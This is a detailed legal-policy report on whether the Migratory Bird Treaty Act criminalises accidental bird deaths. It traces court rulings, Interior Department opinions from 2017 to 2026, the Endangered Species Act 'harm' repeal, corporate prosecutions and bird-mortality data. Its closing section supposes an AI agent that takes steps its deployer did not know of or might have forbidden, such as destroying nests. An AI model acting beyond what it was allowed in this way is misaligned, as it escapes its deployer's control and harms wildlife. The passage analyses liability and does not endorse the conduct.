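If the words, the amendments and the comparison with other statutes still leave a judge in doubt, she can turn to the rule of lenity, which favours the defendant. The rule is justified on the grounds that people should be able to find out in advance what is criminal, and that legislatures, rather than judges, should define crimes. Here it would favour the narrow reading, which makes the fewest people criminals.

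Defendants seldom reach lenity easily, however. In *Moskal v. United States* (1990), which the Department of the Interior quoted, the Supreme Court ruled against the defendant and said that a split among lower courts does not automatically create enough doubt. Judge Caproni would not have reached lenity, because she thought the Act plainly covered accidental deaths. The Eighth Circuit might have, because it called "take" and "kill" ambiguous.

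Lenity also differs from the fair-warning defence that succeeded in Idaho. The judge there asked whether the law gave the farmer, who had taken care and used ordinary methods, notice that he was committing a crime. Lenity depends only on the text. If a court applied it to the Act, the farmer who knew about the geese would benefit along with the one who didn't.

The Obama-era Solicitor could still invoke judicial deference to agencies, but *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended that deference in 2024. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still draw on an agency's view, which carries more weight if the agency adopted it around the time the statute was enacted and has held it consistently since.

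Interior is weak on both counts, having issued two contradictory opinions in 2017 alone. The change also matters less in a criminal case, because the Court had already said in 2014 that the government's interpretation of a criminal statute deserves no deference. An Interior opinion can still determine whom the government refers for prosecution, but it has little power to persuade a judge about the meaning of "kill".

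Section 704 expressly directs the Secretary to determine when and how far to allow the taking and killing of birds, and Congress can still give an agency that kind of discretion after *Loper Bright*. A regulation permitting some accidental deaths on conditions would therefore be easier to defend in court than one redefining "take". But a company needs a permit only if the Act covers such deaths, and judges would decide that for themselves.

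### A ruling or an amendment

The Supreme Court could settle the question for the whole country, but it needs a suitable case. An administration that holds the narrow view does not prosecute companies for accidental deaths, so there are no convictions to appeal. A prosecution that charges only taking, as CITGO's did, could leave the meaning of "kill" undecided. A civil suit against an Interior opinion or regulation might raise the whole question, as the New York case did before the government withdrew its appeal.

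Congress could act without waiting for a case, and members of both parties asked for clarity at the House hearing in March 2026. It would have to define the act itself, either by limiting "take" and "kill" to conduct directed at birds or by stating that the words include deaths that result from other work. Adding "knowingly" to the misdemeanour, as Congress did to the felony in 1986, would not be enough. An operator who finds dead ducks in his tank every spring knows that the tank kills them, but a court that follows the Fifth Circuit could still hold that his conduct was not directed at the ducks.

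## Which reading the government has applied, 2015 to 2026

Congress has never settled what "kill" covers, so the legal risk for the owner of an open oil tank depends heavily on how the Interior Department reads the word. The department changed its reading three times between December 2017 and April 2025, each time under a new president. How long a reading lasts depends partly on whether the department issues it as a legal opinion or a regulation. A new Solicitor can replace an old opinion with a one-page memo, but to change a regulation, an agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and answer them.

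### The two opinions of 2017

In 2015 the department still held the broad reading, but the Fifth Circuit's *CITGO* decision that September made this position less secure. The law firm Troutman attributes M-37041, the Obama-era opinion of January 2017, largely to such recent court decisions. In it, Solicitor Hilary Tompkins confirmed the department's existing practice, but the opinion lasted less than a year.

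Daniel Jorjani, the Principal Deputy Solicitor under the new administration, replaced it with M-37050 on 22 December 2017. Within three weeks, a bipartisan group of former officials, including five former directors of the Fish and Wildlife Service, asked the Interior Secretary to suspend the new opinion, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The Secretary did not suspend it, and in April 2018 the Service told its staff how to apply the opinion.

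M-37050 left the Act and the courts' rulings as they were. A judge in New York could still have convicted an oil company under *FMC*, but the Service's agents, who investigate bird deaths, had to follow the opinion. *The Trump Team’s Incoherence On Migratory Bird Rules*, an article by the environmental news outlet Public Domain, says the opinion "effectively squelched federal investigations" into such deaths.

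Two sets of environmental groups sued in May 2018, and eight states followed in September. The states argued that prosecutions over oil spills and uncovered waste lagoons had given companies a reason to prevent bird deaths. The government replied that the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning no injury of their own that a court could remedy. In July 2019 Judge Caproni let the cases go ahead, but she dismissed the claim that the Service should have asked for public comment on its guidance, because agencies need not do so when they only interpret a law. In August 2020 she vacated both M-37050 and the guidance.

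### A regulation without its opinion

The government appealed in October 2020 while also turning the narrow reading into a regulation, which a later administration would find harder to remove. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service published the rule on 7 January 2021, thirteen days before President Biden took office. Its officials wrote that they "respectfully disagree" with Caproni, and they adopted Jorjani's conclusion "as a matter of both law and policy". Environmental groups sued over it on 19 January.

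The new administration postponed the rule's start from 8 February to 8 March, and on the day it took effect, Interior's lawyers withdrew the opinion behind it. In memo M-37065, *Permanent Withdrawal of Solicitor Opinion M-37050*, Anderson (2021) pointed out that a court had vacated the opinion and that the ruling matched the department's long-standing interpretation. He added that Canada had questioned whether M-37050 was consistent with the 1916 treaty, and that Jorjani had not analysed Canada's concerns.

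For almost nine months in 2021, the Code of Federal Regulations contained the narrow reading while the department's lawyers rejected it. An oil company charged over ducks that drowned that summer could have cited the regulation in its defence, since a Solicitor's memo can't repeal one. The Fish and Wildlife Service therefore had to go through the full rulemaking process. It proposed the repeal in May. According to its *Rulemaking process and timeline*, it published two economic analyses in July and gave the public 30 days to comment on them. The Service's final rule, *Regulations Governing Take of Migratory Birds; Revocation of Provisions* (2021), came out on 4 October and took effect on 3 December.

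### The permit rule that never appeared

The October rule removed the January text from the Code without replacing it. According to the National Law Review, the Service returned to the position that the Act prohibits accidental killing, and would use its discretion about which cases to pursue. It set out its enforcement priorities in the internal Director's Order 225 on the same day.

Officials planned a second regulation that would codify the broad reading and let companies apply for permission to kill birds accidentally. They started with an advance notice, in which an agency asks for ideas before it proposes anything. Winston & Strawn's *US Fish and Wildlife Service Proposes Migratory Bird Permitting Program* explains that the notice suggested exceptions for some activities and general permits for others. The Service thought that voluntary precautions and a limited number of prosecutions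 might not be enough to conserve the birds.

The Service received 56,963 comments, according to *Migratory bird permit plans left unhatched by Fish and Wildlife* (Doyle, 2025). It wrote a draft rule and sent it to the White House office that reviews major regulations, but withdrew it on 1 December 2023, saying it needed to consider additional "technical comments". It published no proposal before the administration ended.

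This delay made the next reversal easier because the new administration had no regulation to repeal. In January 2025, the Second Circuit's *FMC* ruling and Caproni's decision still supported the broad reading, but within the government it rested on a Solicitor's memo and an internal order.

### The return of M-37050

On 3 February 2025 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum ordered officials to suspend, revise or rescind documents that conflicted with the president's order on energy production, including M-37065. On 11 April the acting Solicitor, Gregory Zerzan, repealed it in M-37085, the Interior Department's *Withdrawal of Solicitor Opinion M-37065* (2025). Anderson's withdrawal of M-37050, which he had described as permanent, had lasted four years and a month.

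M-37085 is about a page long. Zerzan cited the two orders and complained that the previous administration had dropped its appeal before the Second Circuit could review Caproni's decision. He wrote that the department "is not convinced that the matter would not have benefited from further review". He did not respond to Caproni's interpretation of "kill" or to Canada's objection. The memo directs every Interior bureau to treat M-37050 as binding, so the department still relies on Jorjani's legal argument.

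Zerzan made an exception for actions within the Southern District of New York, where Caproni sits. That district covers Manhattan, the Bronx and six counties to the north. The leading case for the broad reading, *FMC*, arose from a pond at the FMC plant in Middleport, in the far west of the state. The exception doesn't reach Middleport, so Interior's staff must apply the narrow reading there, although a court there would still have to follow *FMC*.

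The exception may not be enough to make M-37085 lawful. A court that vacates an agency document normally cancels it for everyone, so environmental groups could argue that Zerzan revived something that no longer existed. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Allows Migratory Bird Killings, Cancels Further Protection* (2025) described the reinstatement as defying the 2020 ruling. The department can answer that it issued a new opinion, and that a trial judge's interpretation does not bind the rest of the country. The second point is right, but the new opinion contains no reasoning of its own on what the Act means, so a judge reviewing it will have to consider the arguments Caproni rejected.

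Ten days after M-37085, the Fish and Wildlife Service ended its work on permits. Its notice, *Migratory Bird Permits; Authorizing the Incidental Take of Migratory Birds; Withdrawal* (2025), gives Burgum's order as the only reason. The withdrawal did not change the law in April 2025, because the 2021 notice had only announced a possible scheme. Sidley's *Fish and Wildlife Revives Incidental Take Saga* concludes that it therefore had no practical effect, but companies worried about future prosecution lost their best prospect of a permit that would have protected them.

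### An exception for wind farms

On 29 July 2025, less than four months after M-37085, Burgum announced several measures against what he called special treatment for wind energy. One was to review bird deaths at wind farms on migration routes and determine whether they "qualify as 'incidental' takings" under the 1918 Act. Under the department's own opinion, the answer did not matter because the Act allowed such takings.

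William Woody, a former chief of law enforcement at the Fish and Wildlife Service, told Public Domain that the government seemed to be "aligning with the 10th Circuit", which has held oil operators criminally liable for bird deaths they could foresee. That position would be coherent if it applied to everyone, but M-37050 rejects the foreseeability test, even though the owner of an oil tank can foresee dead ducks at least as easily as a wind company can foresee dead hawks.

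Burgum told Fox News that the country's 76,000 wind turbines must be killing a substantial number of birds. Public Domain replied that, according to federal data, fossil fuel operations, tall buildings, power lines and cats kill far more. The comparison doesn't excuse the wind industry, but it makes a policy of investigating turbines alone hard to defend, particularly as the same officials had adopted an opinion that includes a complaint about prosecutors choosing their targets.

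In Bloomberg Government's *Advocates See Trump's Move to Kill Wind as Legally Vulnerable*, former Interior deputy solicitor Travis Annatoyn pointed out that to punish wind companies, Interior would have to argue that the Act covers accidental deaths after declaring that it does not. A company could cite M-37085 in its defense.

The review does not seem to have changed the department's reading. In *Migratory Bird Incidental Take*, a set of slides from May 2026, the Fish and Wildlife Service still held that the Act "does not prohibit incidental take" and listed no exception for wind. It also confirmed that it had rescinded Director's Order 225.

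Wind companies had more trouble with eagles, which have a separate statute and a permit system for accidental deaths. In January 2025 the Service stopped issuing eagle permits to wind farms. According to the National Law Review's *What to Watch for in 2026* (2026), it issued none for about a year and then 34 in two weeks. Industry groups had sued by then, but an Interior official testified that the Service lifted the ban to comply with another court's ruling against the administration's wind policy. Casper (2026), in *Renew Northeast v. United States Department of Interior*, accepted this explanation and dismissed the challenge as moot.

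The episode shows how much a permit system depends on the officials who run it. An oil company needs no permit if the Act doesn't cover accidental bird deaths in its tank, but a wind farm that expects to kill eagles needs one, and the government could put all such wind farms at legal risk by refusing to issue permits.

### The same test for endangered species

In 2026 the administration extended the narrow reading to the Endangered Species Act, which courts had long treated as broader than the Migratory Bird Treaty Act. Since 1975, regulations under the Endangered Species Act had defined "harm" to include damage to habitat. After a revision in 1981, the damage counted only if it actually killed or injured wildlife. On 14 July 2026 the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service, which looks after most protected sea life, repealed their definitions of "harm", effective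 14 September.

The agencies explained their reasoning in the Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026). The Supreme Court had upheld the old definition in *Sweet Home* in 1995, but only as a reasonable interpretation that deserved deference. The agencies said that after *Loper Bright* ended such deference, they had to adopt the single best reading. They concluded that this was the reading in Justice Scalia's *Sweet Home* dissent, which would have limited taking to acts aimed "immediately and intentionally" at a particular animal.

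But *Loper Bright* also left in force earlier decisions that had relied on deference. The officials answered that *Sweet Home* had held only that the old definition was allowed, not that it was required. Justice O'Connor had written in 1995 that nothing in the decision stopped the agency from narrowing its rule later. This is a good argument for letting an agency change its interpretation, but it is weaker support for Scalia's reading, because the majority also relied on the text, including the 1982 provision for incidental-taking permits.

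If taking must always be deliberate, those permits seem to have little purpose. The officials gave the example of a boat that fishes for a common species and inevitably catches an endangered one. Its crew does aim at fish, much as a hunter aims at a duck and hits the grebe behind it. But Congress wrote the permits for any "otherwise lawful activity", a very broad phrase to use for only fishing and similar activities.

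On the day the repeal took effect, both agencies sent their staff identical memos applying Scalia's test to every form of taking, including killing. According to Mondaq's *Rescission Of The “Harm” Rule*, the Fish and Wildlife Service's memo requires that a person deliberately act on a living animal and that the act affect it without any intervening cause. Under the memo, the method is irrelevant as long as the person aims at the animal, and changing habitat that no animal occupies is never taking.

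Knowing that animals will die makes no difference under this test or under the narrow reading of the bird law. Experts told the Associated Press that a timber company could now log a forest even if it knew that birds in the trees would die (Brown, 2026, *Trump administration allows inadvertent killing of endangered species*). The northern spotted owl still had the Endangered Species Act after the Ninth Circuit's logging decision, but in Interior's view it has now lost protection under both statutes.

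The memos also weaken the Fifth Circuit's argument that the 1918 Act excludes accidental deaths because it omits the words "harm" and "harass". If those words cover only deliberate acts, their omission doesn't show that the Act excludes accidents. The government can still rely on Scalia's account of what "take" has always meant, but it can no longer easily make the argument from the omitted words as well.

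Federal agencies must still check that projects they approve or pay for won't threaten a listed species' survival. This requirement doesn't cover a landowner who needs no federal approval. In a July 2026 complaint, the Center for Biological Diversity (2026) and other groups argued that the old system let projects go ahead if they limited and made up for the harm they did.

Seven lawsuits are challenging the repeal, three in northern California, three in western Washington and one in South Carolina. In one, a group of states objects in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* that the government has eliminated established protection for habitat. On 1 October the conservation groups in one of the Washington cases added claims against the memos. They say the memos contradict the statute and that the agencies should have sought public comment first, according to Common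 Dreams' *Conservation Groups Ramp Up Fight Against 'Despicable' Trump Assault on Endangered Species*. Caproni's court rejected a similar demand for comment in 2019, so the argument about the statute is probably the more promising one. By mid-October the Justice Department was defending the repeal in court, as Fortozo (2026) reported in *DOJ defends rule rescinding 'harm' definition*.

All seven cases concern the Endangered Species Act. A ruling for the plaintiffs could discredit the reasoning that the government also uses for birds, but it would leave M-37085 in force.

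| Date | Document | Reading | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2017 | M-37041 | Broad | Ended December 2017 |
| 22 December 2017 | M-37050 | Narrow | Back in force since April 2025, except in the Southern District of New York |
| 11 August 2020 | Caproni's ruling against M-37050 | Broad | Stands, without review on appeal |
| 7 January 2021 | Fish and Wildlife Service rule | Narrow | In effect only from 8 March to 3 December 2021 |
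| 8 March 2021 | M-37065 | Broad | Ended April 2025 |
| 4 October 2021 | Revocation of the January rule | Broad | The January text remains out of the Code |
| 4 October 2021 | Advance notice on permits | Broad | Ended April 2025 |
| December 2023 | Draft permit rule | Broad | Never published |
| 11 April 2025 | M-37085 | Narrow | In force |
| 29 July 2025 | Review of bird deaths at wind farms | Unclear | No change to M-37085 |
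| 14 July 2026 | Repeal of "harm" (Endangered Species Act) | Narrow | In effect; seven lawsuits |
| 14 September 2026 | Memos on "take" (Endangered Species Act) | Narrow | In effect; under challenge |

### What an Interior opinion cannot do

A judge who disagrees with an M-Opinion can ignore it or block it. On 1 May 2025, three weeks after M-37085, Zerzan did the same for offshore wind, withdrawing a Biden-era opinion and restoring one of Jorjani's. In April 2026 Casper found that a challenge to the restored opinion was likely to succeed and barred the government from enforcing it while the case continued. Her ruling concerned a different statute, but it shows that a court can block an opinion restored this way, and a court in New York has already heard a case that environmental groups brought over M-37050.

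An opinion also does not bind the next Solicitor. Successors from the other party withdrew opinions by Tompkins, Jorjani and Anderson, and a later Solicitor could withdraw Zerzan's. The Justice Department, which brings the prosecutions, is separate from Interior.

The most serious limitation for a company is that an opinion doesn't make past deaths lawful. Federal prosecutors generally have five years from an offence to bring charges, so if ducks drown in the oil tank in June 2026, the government has until June 2031 to prosecute. A new president takes office in January 2029, and if that president's officials adopt the broad reading, they could bring charges over birds that died as far back as January 2024.

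The company would have a reasonable defence. In a 1973 case about industrial waste in a Pennsylvania river, the Supreme Court held that a company must have the chance to show that the government's own regulations had misled it about what an old statute prohibited. An oil company could make the same claim about M-37085, but it would have to prove that it had reasonably relied on the opinion. A prosecutor could answer that the department had reversed itself repeatedly, and that M-37085 acknowledges that a court ruled against the opinion it restores. The defence is probably stronger in Texas, where the Fifth Circuit agrees with the department, than in Connecticut, where the Second Circuit's ruling is binding.

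The same risk exists under the Endangered Species Act, which also lets private groups sue companies directly. The National Law Review therefore expects some companies to keep applying for permits that the government may no longer think they need. Mondaq's *NMFS Issues “Harm” Recission Guidance* notes that neither memo explains how the agencies will handle such applications. The owner of the oil tank cannot apply for a similar permit under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act.

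### State law and the bill in Congress

A change in Interior's view doesn't stop a state from enforcing its own wildlife law. California's code defines "take" as "hunt, pursue, catch, capture, or kill", which is close to the federal list. In 1992 a state appeals court ruled that an irrigation district took protected salmon when its pumps killed them, rejecting the district's argument that the word covered only hunting and fishing. The case was about endangered fish, but the definition also applies to birds, so a company in California could be guilty under state law even if the federal government doesn't consider the bird deaths in its tank a violation.

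California also bans taking the migratory birds that the federal Act lists, except as federal regulations allow. In 2019 the legislature tied those exceptions mainly to the federal rules in force before 2017, so that the Trump administration could not weaken state law by changing them. It set this change to expire on 20 January 2025. Even under the older wording, M-37085 does not create an exception, because it is an opinion and not a regulation. A new federal rule could create one.

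Congress could end the cycle nationwide. On 11 October 2024 Representatives Jared Huffman, a California Democrat, and Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the Migratory Bird Protection Act. The Harvard programme reports that the bill would have added rules on accidental killing to the 1918 Act, allowed civil penalties for such killing, and required the Service to set up a modern permit system. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing the bill.

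Civil penalties would address much of the complaint that the broad reading turns ordinary businesses into criminals. Under such a law, the owner of the oil tank could get a permit and follow its conditions, or pay a fine without a criminal conviction. A new Solicitor could not undo the law with a memo. An unsympathetic administration could still refuse to issue permits, as the Service did for eagles in 2025, and the companies would then be worse off than they are under M-37085.

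## Whether broad liability is workable and saves birds

Without a permit system, the broad reading depends on criminal prosecution alone. Opponents say this makes almost everyone a criminal, and supporters say it has made companies protect birds. Both claims depend on facts the courts barely examined, including how many birds die and what kills them.

### What kills birds

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service publishes a table of estimated yearly bird deaths from human causes. The figures are dated 2017 and come from other researchers' studies. The last column below adds the people who could be criminals under a literal version of the broad reading.

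| Cause | Low estimate | High estimate | Middle figure | Possible offender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1.4 billion | 3.7 billion | 2.4 billion | Owner who lets the cat out |
| Building glass | 365 million | 988 million | 599 million | Owner of the building |
| Vehicles | 89 million | 340 million | 214.5 million | Driver |
| Poison | none given | none given | 72 million | Person who spreads it |
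| Collisions with power lines | 8 million | 57.3 million | 25.5 million | Electricity company |
| Communication towers | none given | none given | 6.6 million | Owner of the tower |
| Electrocution | 900,000 | 11.6 million | 5.6 million | Electricity company |
| Oil pits | 500,000 | 1 million | 750,000 | Operator of the pit |
| Wind turbines on land | 140,438 | 327,586 | 234,012 | Wind company |

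The middle figures look more exact than they are. Those for vehicles, oil pits and wind turbines are midpoints between the low and high estimates. The January 2017 version of the Service's *Threats to Birds* gave 303.5 million for building glass, the midpoint between 7 million and 600 million. The Service then switched to a figure from a 2014 study that was nearly twice as high. *What's Killing Birds in the US* (2025), a brief by the consultancy Western EcoSystems Technology that draws partly on newer studies, gives 96 million deaths for vehicles, less than half the Service's figure, and 304,217 for wind turbines, about 30 percent more than the Service's.

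The main causes rank in nearly the same order in all three versions, though, with cats, buildings and vehicles first. Turbines kill fewer than a thousandth as many birds as buildings do. The Service thinks habitat loss is by far the greatest threat but has no estimate of the deaths it causes, and even the Obama-era Solicitor interpreted the Act as excluding such indirect deaths.

If every unpermitted killing is a crime, American drivers commit nearly 600,000 crimes a day by the Service's middle estimate. At $15,000 each, a year's fines would come to about $3.2 trillion. The true number of offences would be smaller because the estimates include unprotected birds, such as house sparrows, and because a driver who hits three birds at once commits one offence if courts follow *Corbin Farm*. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove that a cat's owner had killed a bird, and many cats have no owner.

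Still, Jorjani was right that a literal reading would make a potential criminal of anyone who "owns a cat, drives a car, or owns a home", as quoted by Public Domain. According to *A Summary and Comparison of Bird Mortality from Anthropogenic Causes*, a survey of the research, many bird deaths from these everyday causes would count as unlawful under federal wildlife laws. The best-known prosecutions have involved very different cases.

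### Four guilty pleas

The largest bird case began on 20 April 2010, when BP's Macondo well blew out under the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed eleven men. In November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to fourteen counts and pay $4 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Agrees to Plead Guilty to Felony Manslaughter*. A federal judge in Louisiana accepted the plea in January 2013, as the department reported in *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*.

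One of the fourteen counts concerned migratory birds, and the Environmental Law Institute puts the fine for it at $100 million. The Act's maximum fine is $15,000, but prosecutors can instead seek up to twice what the offender gained or others lost. They could also seek this alternative fine from the owner of the open oil tank, and might measure the gain by the money the company saved by not installing a net.

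Searchers collected more than 8,500 dead and impaired birds during the BP spill, according to the *Overview of avian toxicity studies* (2017). Ocean Conservancy's *What We Know Now About the BP Oil Disaster* (2015) reports that the officials responsible for assessing the damage estimated 56,100 to 102,400 deaths, a range they called very conservative. A study described by Oceana (2014), another conservation group, estimated 600,000 to 800,000, on the theory that most of the bodies sank or decomposed at sea. BP objected that the study's models rested on general assumptions. The exact number did not affect the conviction, since BP faced a single count.

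BP admitted that its two senior supervisors on the rig had seen clear signs of oil and gas flowing into the well, a warning about the well rather than about birds, and had not taken obvious steps to prevent a blowout. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Memorandum in Support of Proposed Guilty Plea* (2013) describes the supervisors' negligence as a proximate cause of the bird deaths. On those facts, BP would have been guilty under the foreseeability reading, and even under a law that required negligence, but the narrow reading would have cleared it on the bird count. BP pleaded guilty more than two years before the Fifth Circuit, which covers Louisiana, adopted the narrow reading in *CITGO*.

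The first criminal case against a wind company ended in November 2013, when Duke Energy Renewables pleaded guilty over 14 golden eagles and 149 other birds, including hawks, larks and wrens. It had found them dead since 2009 at two Wyoming wind farms with 176 turbines. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Utility Company Sentenced in Wyoming for Killing Protected Birds at Wind Projects*, the company paid $1 million, of which $400,000 was a fine and the rest went to restitution and eagle conservation. Duke also had to follow a plan to prevent further deaths, at a cost of about $600,000 a year. The Fish and Wildlife Service had warned Duke about collisions before it built the farms, and Duke acknowledged building them in a way it knew would probably kill birds.

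In 2014, the Justice Department announced a similar case against PacifiCorp Energy, which had found 38 golden eagles and 336 other birds dead at two Wyoming wind farms with 237 turbines. PacifiCorp paid $2.5 million, again including a $400,000 fine. Prosecutors alleged that it had not made all reasonable efforts to avoid the deaths when it built the farms, despite earlier guidance from the Service.

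ESI Energy, a subsidiary of NextEra, received much more specific advice. In March 2019 the Service wrote to the company's agents about two wind farms planned at Cedar Springs, Wyoming. Calculations by the developer's own consultant implied that the farms could kill 44 golden eagles and 23 bald eagles in their first five years. The Service recommended not building them, and repeated the advice at a meeting in July and in letters in September. It also suggested shutting the turbines down by day in certain seasons if the company went ahead. The company built the farms without that restriction, and by January 2022 people had found nine dead golden eagles near the turbines.

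According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ESI Energy LLC, Wholly Owned Subsidiary of Nextera Energy Resources LLC*, ESI pleaded guilty to three counts under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act. ESI acknowledged that at least 150 eagles had died at 50 of its 154 wind farms since 2012. In April 2022, a court sentenced it to pay a fine of $1,861,600 and restitution of $6,210,991. ESI also agreed to spend up to $27 million on protecting eagles during its five years of probation, and to pay $29,623 for each eagle killed in the future.

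When the Service wrote to ESI's agents in 2019, Interior's official view was that the 1918 Act did not cover accidental deaths. The letters urged ESI to get a permit under the separate eagle law. At one of the Cedar Springs farms, people began finding dead eagles in about April 2021, when the narrow regulation was in effect. The government believed ESI had broken both laws but accepted a plea under the 1918 Act alone, partly because the company agreed to apply for permits. A company that relies on Interior's current reading therefore has some reason to worry about the next administration.

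All three wind cases arose in the Tenth Circuit, where prosecutors must show that the deaths were foreseeable. Earlier warnings made this easy to show, especially the written forecasts that ESI's agents received. None of the four companies was in the position of Dale Walker, who had no idea in 2007 that birds were dying in his equipment. All four pleaded guilty, so no appeals court ruled in these cases on how far the broad reading extends.

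### Who draws the line

The government's practice was to warn companies before prosecuting them. When Duke pleaded guilty, William Woody, then an assistant director of the Service, said the agency worked with companies that made "all reasonable efforts to avoid killing migratory birds" and would refer others for prosecution. The Service had described such efforts for wind farms in voluntary guidelines in 2003 and 2012. Companies were advised to survey the birds at a site, consult the agency and decide whether the risk was too high. If they went ahead, they were to place the turbines where they would kill the fewest birds. These steps come before construction because, as the Justice Department explained, the only known way to make a badly placed turbine safe was to shut it down.

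In October 2021 the Service put its general practice in writing in Director's Order 225, *Incidental Take of Migratory Birds*. Members of the public whose lawful activities killed birds were not a priority for enforcement, and neither were companies that followed "beneficial practices", meaning known ways to avoid or reduce deaths. Agents were to concentrate on deaths caused by illegal activity and on foreseeable deaths that a business had not used known practices to prevent.

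Under this order, a driver who hit a robin was unlikely to be prosecuted, and the oil company could protect itself by putting a net over its tank. Walker's second conviction would also have been less likely, because he had capped his exhaust pipes by then, although an agent might have argued that he should have covered the other openings. The order was close to the reasonable-care defence that the Tenth Circuit left out of its test. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the policy, the Service accepted that some birds might die even when a company followed the best practices.

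But the order was only a policy for the Service's own staff, and by its own terms it created no right that anyone could enforce against the government. If prosecutors had charged the oil company after it installed a net, the company could not have used the order to get the case dismissed.

Freudenthal, Quarles and Barho (2018), in *A Pendulum Seldom Stops in the Middle*, object that officials can use this kind of discretion to make law. Freudenthal is a former governor of Wyoming, and the other two are lawyers in private practice. Their example is oil and gas drilling on federal land. Service offices recommended staying a quarter of a mile to a mile away from raptor nests for up to eight months of the year, even where no bird had used the nest for years. The recommendations were nominally voluntary, but a company that ignored them risked a criminal charge, because the Act has no civil penalty.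 The assurances given to companies that complied did not bar prosecution.

This is a good objection to how the Service issued the guidance, since it did not ask for public comment. It is a weaker objection to the broad reading of the Act. Drilling near an empty nest kills no birds, so a court could reject the nest guidance and still hold that the Act covers ducks drowned in oil.

Discretion also makes it easier to treat industries differently. The oil industry had complained for years that the government prosecuted it over a handful of birds in waste pits while sparing wind farms, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). The Duke case partly addressed that complaint, and by then the Service was investigating 18 wind cases and had referred about six to the Justice Department (The Washington Times, 2013). In 2025 Burgum reversed the imbalance by ordering a review of bird deaths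 only at wind farms.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service rescinded Order 225 on 12 March 2025, thirty days before M-37085 restored the narrow reading. During those thirty days, Interior's legal opinion still treated accidental killing as a crime, but the Service's agents had no order on whom to leave alone. Nobody was likely to be charged over a robin that month, but only an internal document had protected ordinary drivers, and officials could cancel it without replacing it.

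Congress could give such limits the force of law. A 2025 House bill, according to the copy on Congress.wiki, would have the department write permit rules for each industry and keep enforcing Order 225 until they were ready. Officials would have to offer a hearing before imposing a penalty and consider the company's good faith. A company that had netted its tank would then not have to rely only on a prosecutor's restraint.

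### Whether the threat of prosecution saves birds

Supporters of the broad reading say that the threat of prosecution mattered more than the cases themselves. In American Bird Conservancy's *Weakened Migratory Bird Treaty Act Is a Major Setback for Wildlife Conservation*, the group's president, Michael Parr, said that the Act had led companies to screen off waste pits and mark power lines, and that the few prosecutions had followed multiple warnings. His account is plausible and fits what happened to Duke and ESI, but he gave no figures. The group also claimed that companies now have no incentive to protect birds. That goes too far, since Texas still requires nets over large open tanks, for example, and a separate statute still protects eagles.

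Oil pits should be the best test, because a net is a simple change that an inspector can see and the government has prosecuted pit operators since the 1970s. But the Service's estimate of 500,000 to 1 million deaths a year can't show whether deaths fell as companies installed nets, because it rests on one study from 2006 and is the same in both versions of the table.

The charges against ESI contain better evidence, although it comes from prosecutors, who alleged that some rival wind companies had changed their plans, obtained eagle permits or paid compensation for the eagles they killed, and that ESI gained a competitive advantage by not doing so. Legal risk apparently changed how some companies behaved. But they were responding at least partly to the eagle law, under which they could apply for permits, so the 1918 Act does not explain all of the change. ESI kept building after Duke and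 PacifiCorp were convicted. It and its affiliates received hundreds of millions of dollars in tax credits for wind power, compared with a fine and restitution of about $8 million.

BP's case provides almost no evidence about deterrence. The company was already liable for manslaughter and for water pollution, and it was fined $1.15 billion for the pollution. The prospect of paying another $100 million for killing birds probably did not affect how anyone ran the well.

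Public Domain reported that M-37050 squelched federal investigations into bird deaths, but it gave no numbers. Even a precise count of investigations would not show how many birds died. Agents open fewer cases when their department tells them the conduct is legal, whether or not companies respond by taking down their nets.

The government's forecasts have a related weakness. The Service analysed the likely effects of the narrow rule in 2020, and the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* records that it did the same for the rule's repeal in 2021. To predict how many birds a change in the law will kill or save, analysts must assume how many companies would drop their precautions without the threat of prosecution, which is the point in dispute. The narrow rule lasted less than nine months, too short a time to check the assumption.

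Even if liability prevented every bird death from oil pits, wind turbines and electrocution, the national total would barely change. Together, these causes account for about 6.6 million deaths a year, or 0.2 percent of the 3.3 billion in the Service's table. Licensed hunters legally shoot 40 to 50 million game birds a year, according to Western EcoSystems Technology. But a national total is a poor measure of harm to a scarce species. ESI's 150 eagle deaths are a tiny fraction of a total made up mostly of birds killed by cats, yet golden eagles in the West may be particularly susceptible to turbines, according to the Justice Department.

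A better test would compare places where the legal risk differs and little else does. The Permian Basin, an oil-producing region shared by Texas and New Mexico, is a good candidate. Since 2015 an accidental death in a Texas pit has probably been lawful under the Act, while a foreseeable one in New Mexico has remained a crime under the Tenth Circuit's rule. Researchers would have to search a fixed sample of pits in each state over several years, and allow for bodies that sink or that scavengers remove and for each state's own netting rules. The federal reversals of 2017, 2021 and 2025 offer a second comparison, but only at sites where somebody counted birds throughout.

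Few companies have a good reason to keep such counts. Duke and PacifiCorp were charged over carcasses they had found themselves. A company that fears prosecution may prefer not to look for dead birds, and other companies gain little by looking. The 2015 law on bridge swallows avoids this problem by letting builders take the birds lawfully only if they report the ones they take. A permit for oil pits or power lines could do the same, and it would produce the missing figures without punishing the companies that collected them.

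## Who answers for harm an AI agent did not aim at

When birds die in an open oil tank, a court that cares about aim only has to consider the tank's owner, because the tank makes no choices. An AI agent, however, chooses its own steps towards a goal that somebody gave it. Its deployer, the person or company that puts it to work, may not know those steps and might have forbidden some of them. An agent can therefore direct its actions at something that no person was aiming at. This creates a problem for any law that makes aim part of a crime, as the Migratory Bird Treaty Act does on its narrow reading.

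### Goals, means and side effects

Suppose a landscaping company uses an agent to plan and steer its mowers and tree-clearing machines. If a customer asks it to remove the swallows' nests from her barn, destroying the nests is the agent's goal. If she only asks it to remove ivy from the wall, and it knocks down a nest because the nest blocks the cutter, destroying the nest is a means. If it mows her field and cuts through a nest hidden in the grass, destroying the nest is a side effect, meaning a change the agent causes that is neither its goal nor a means to its goal.

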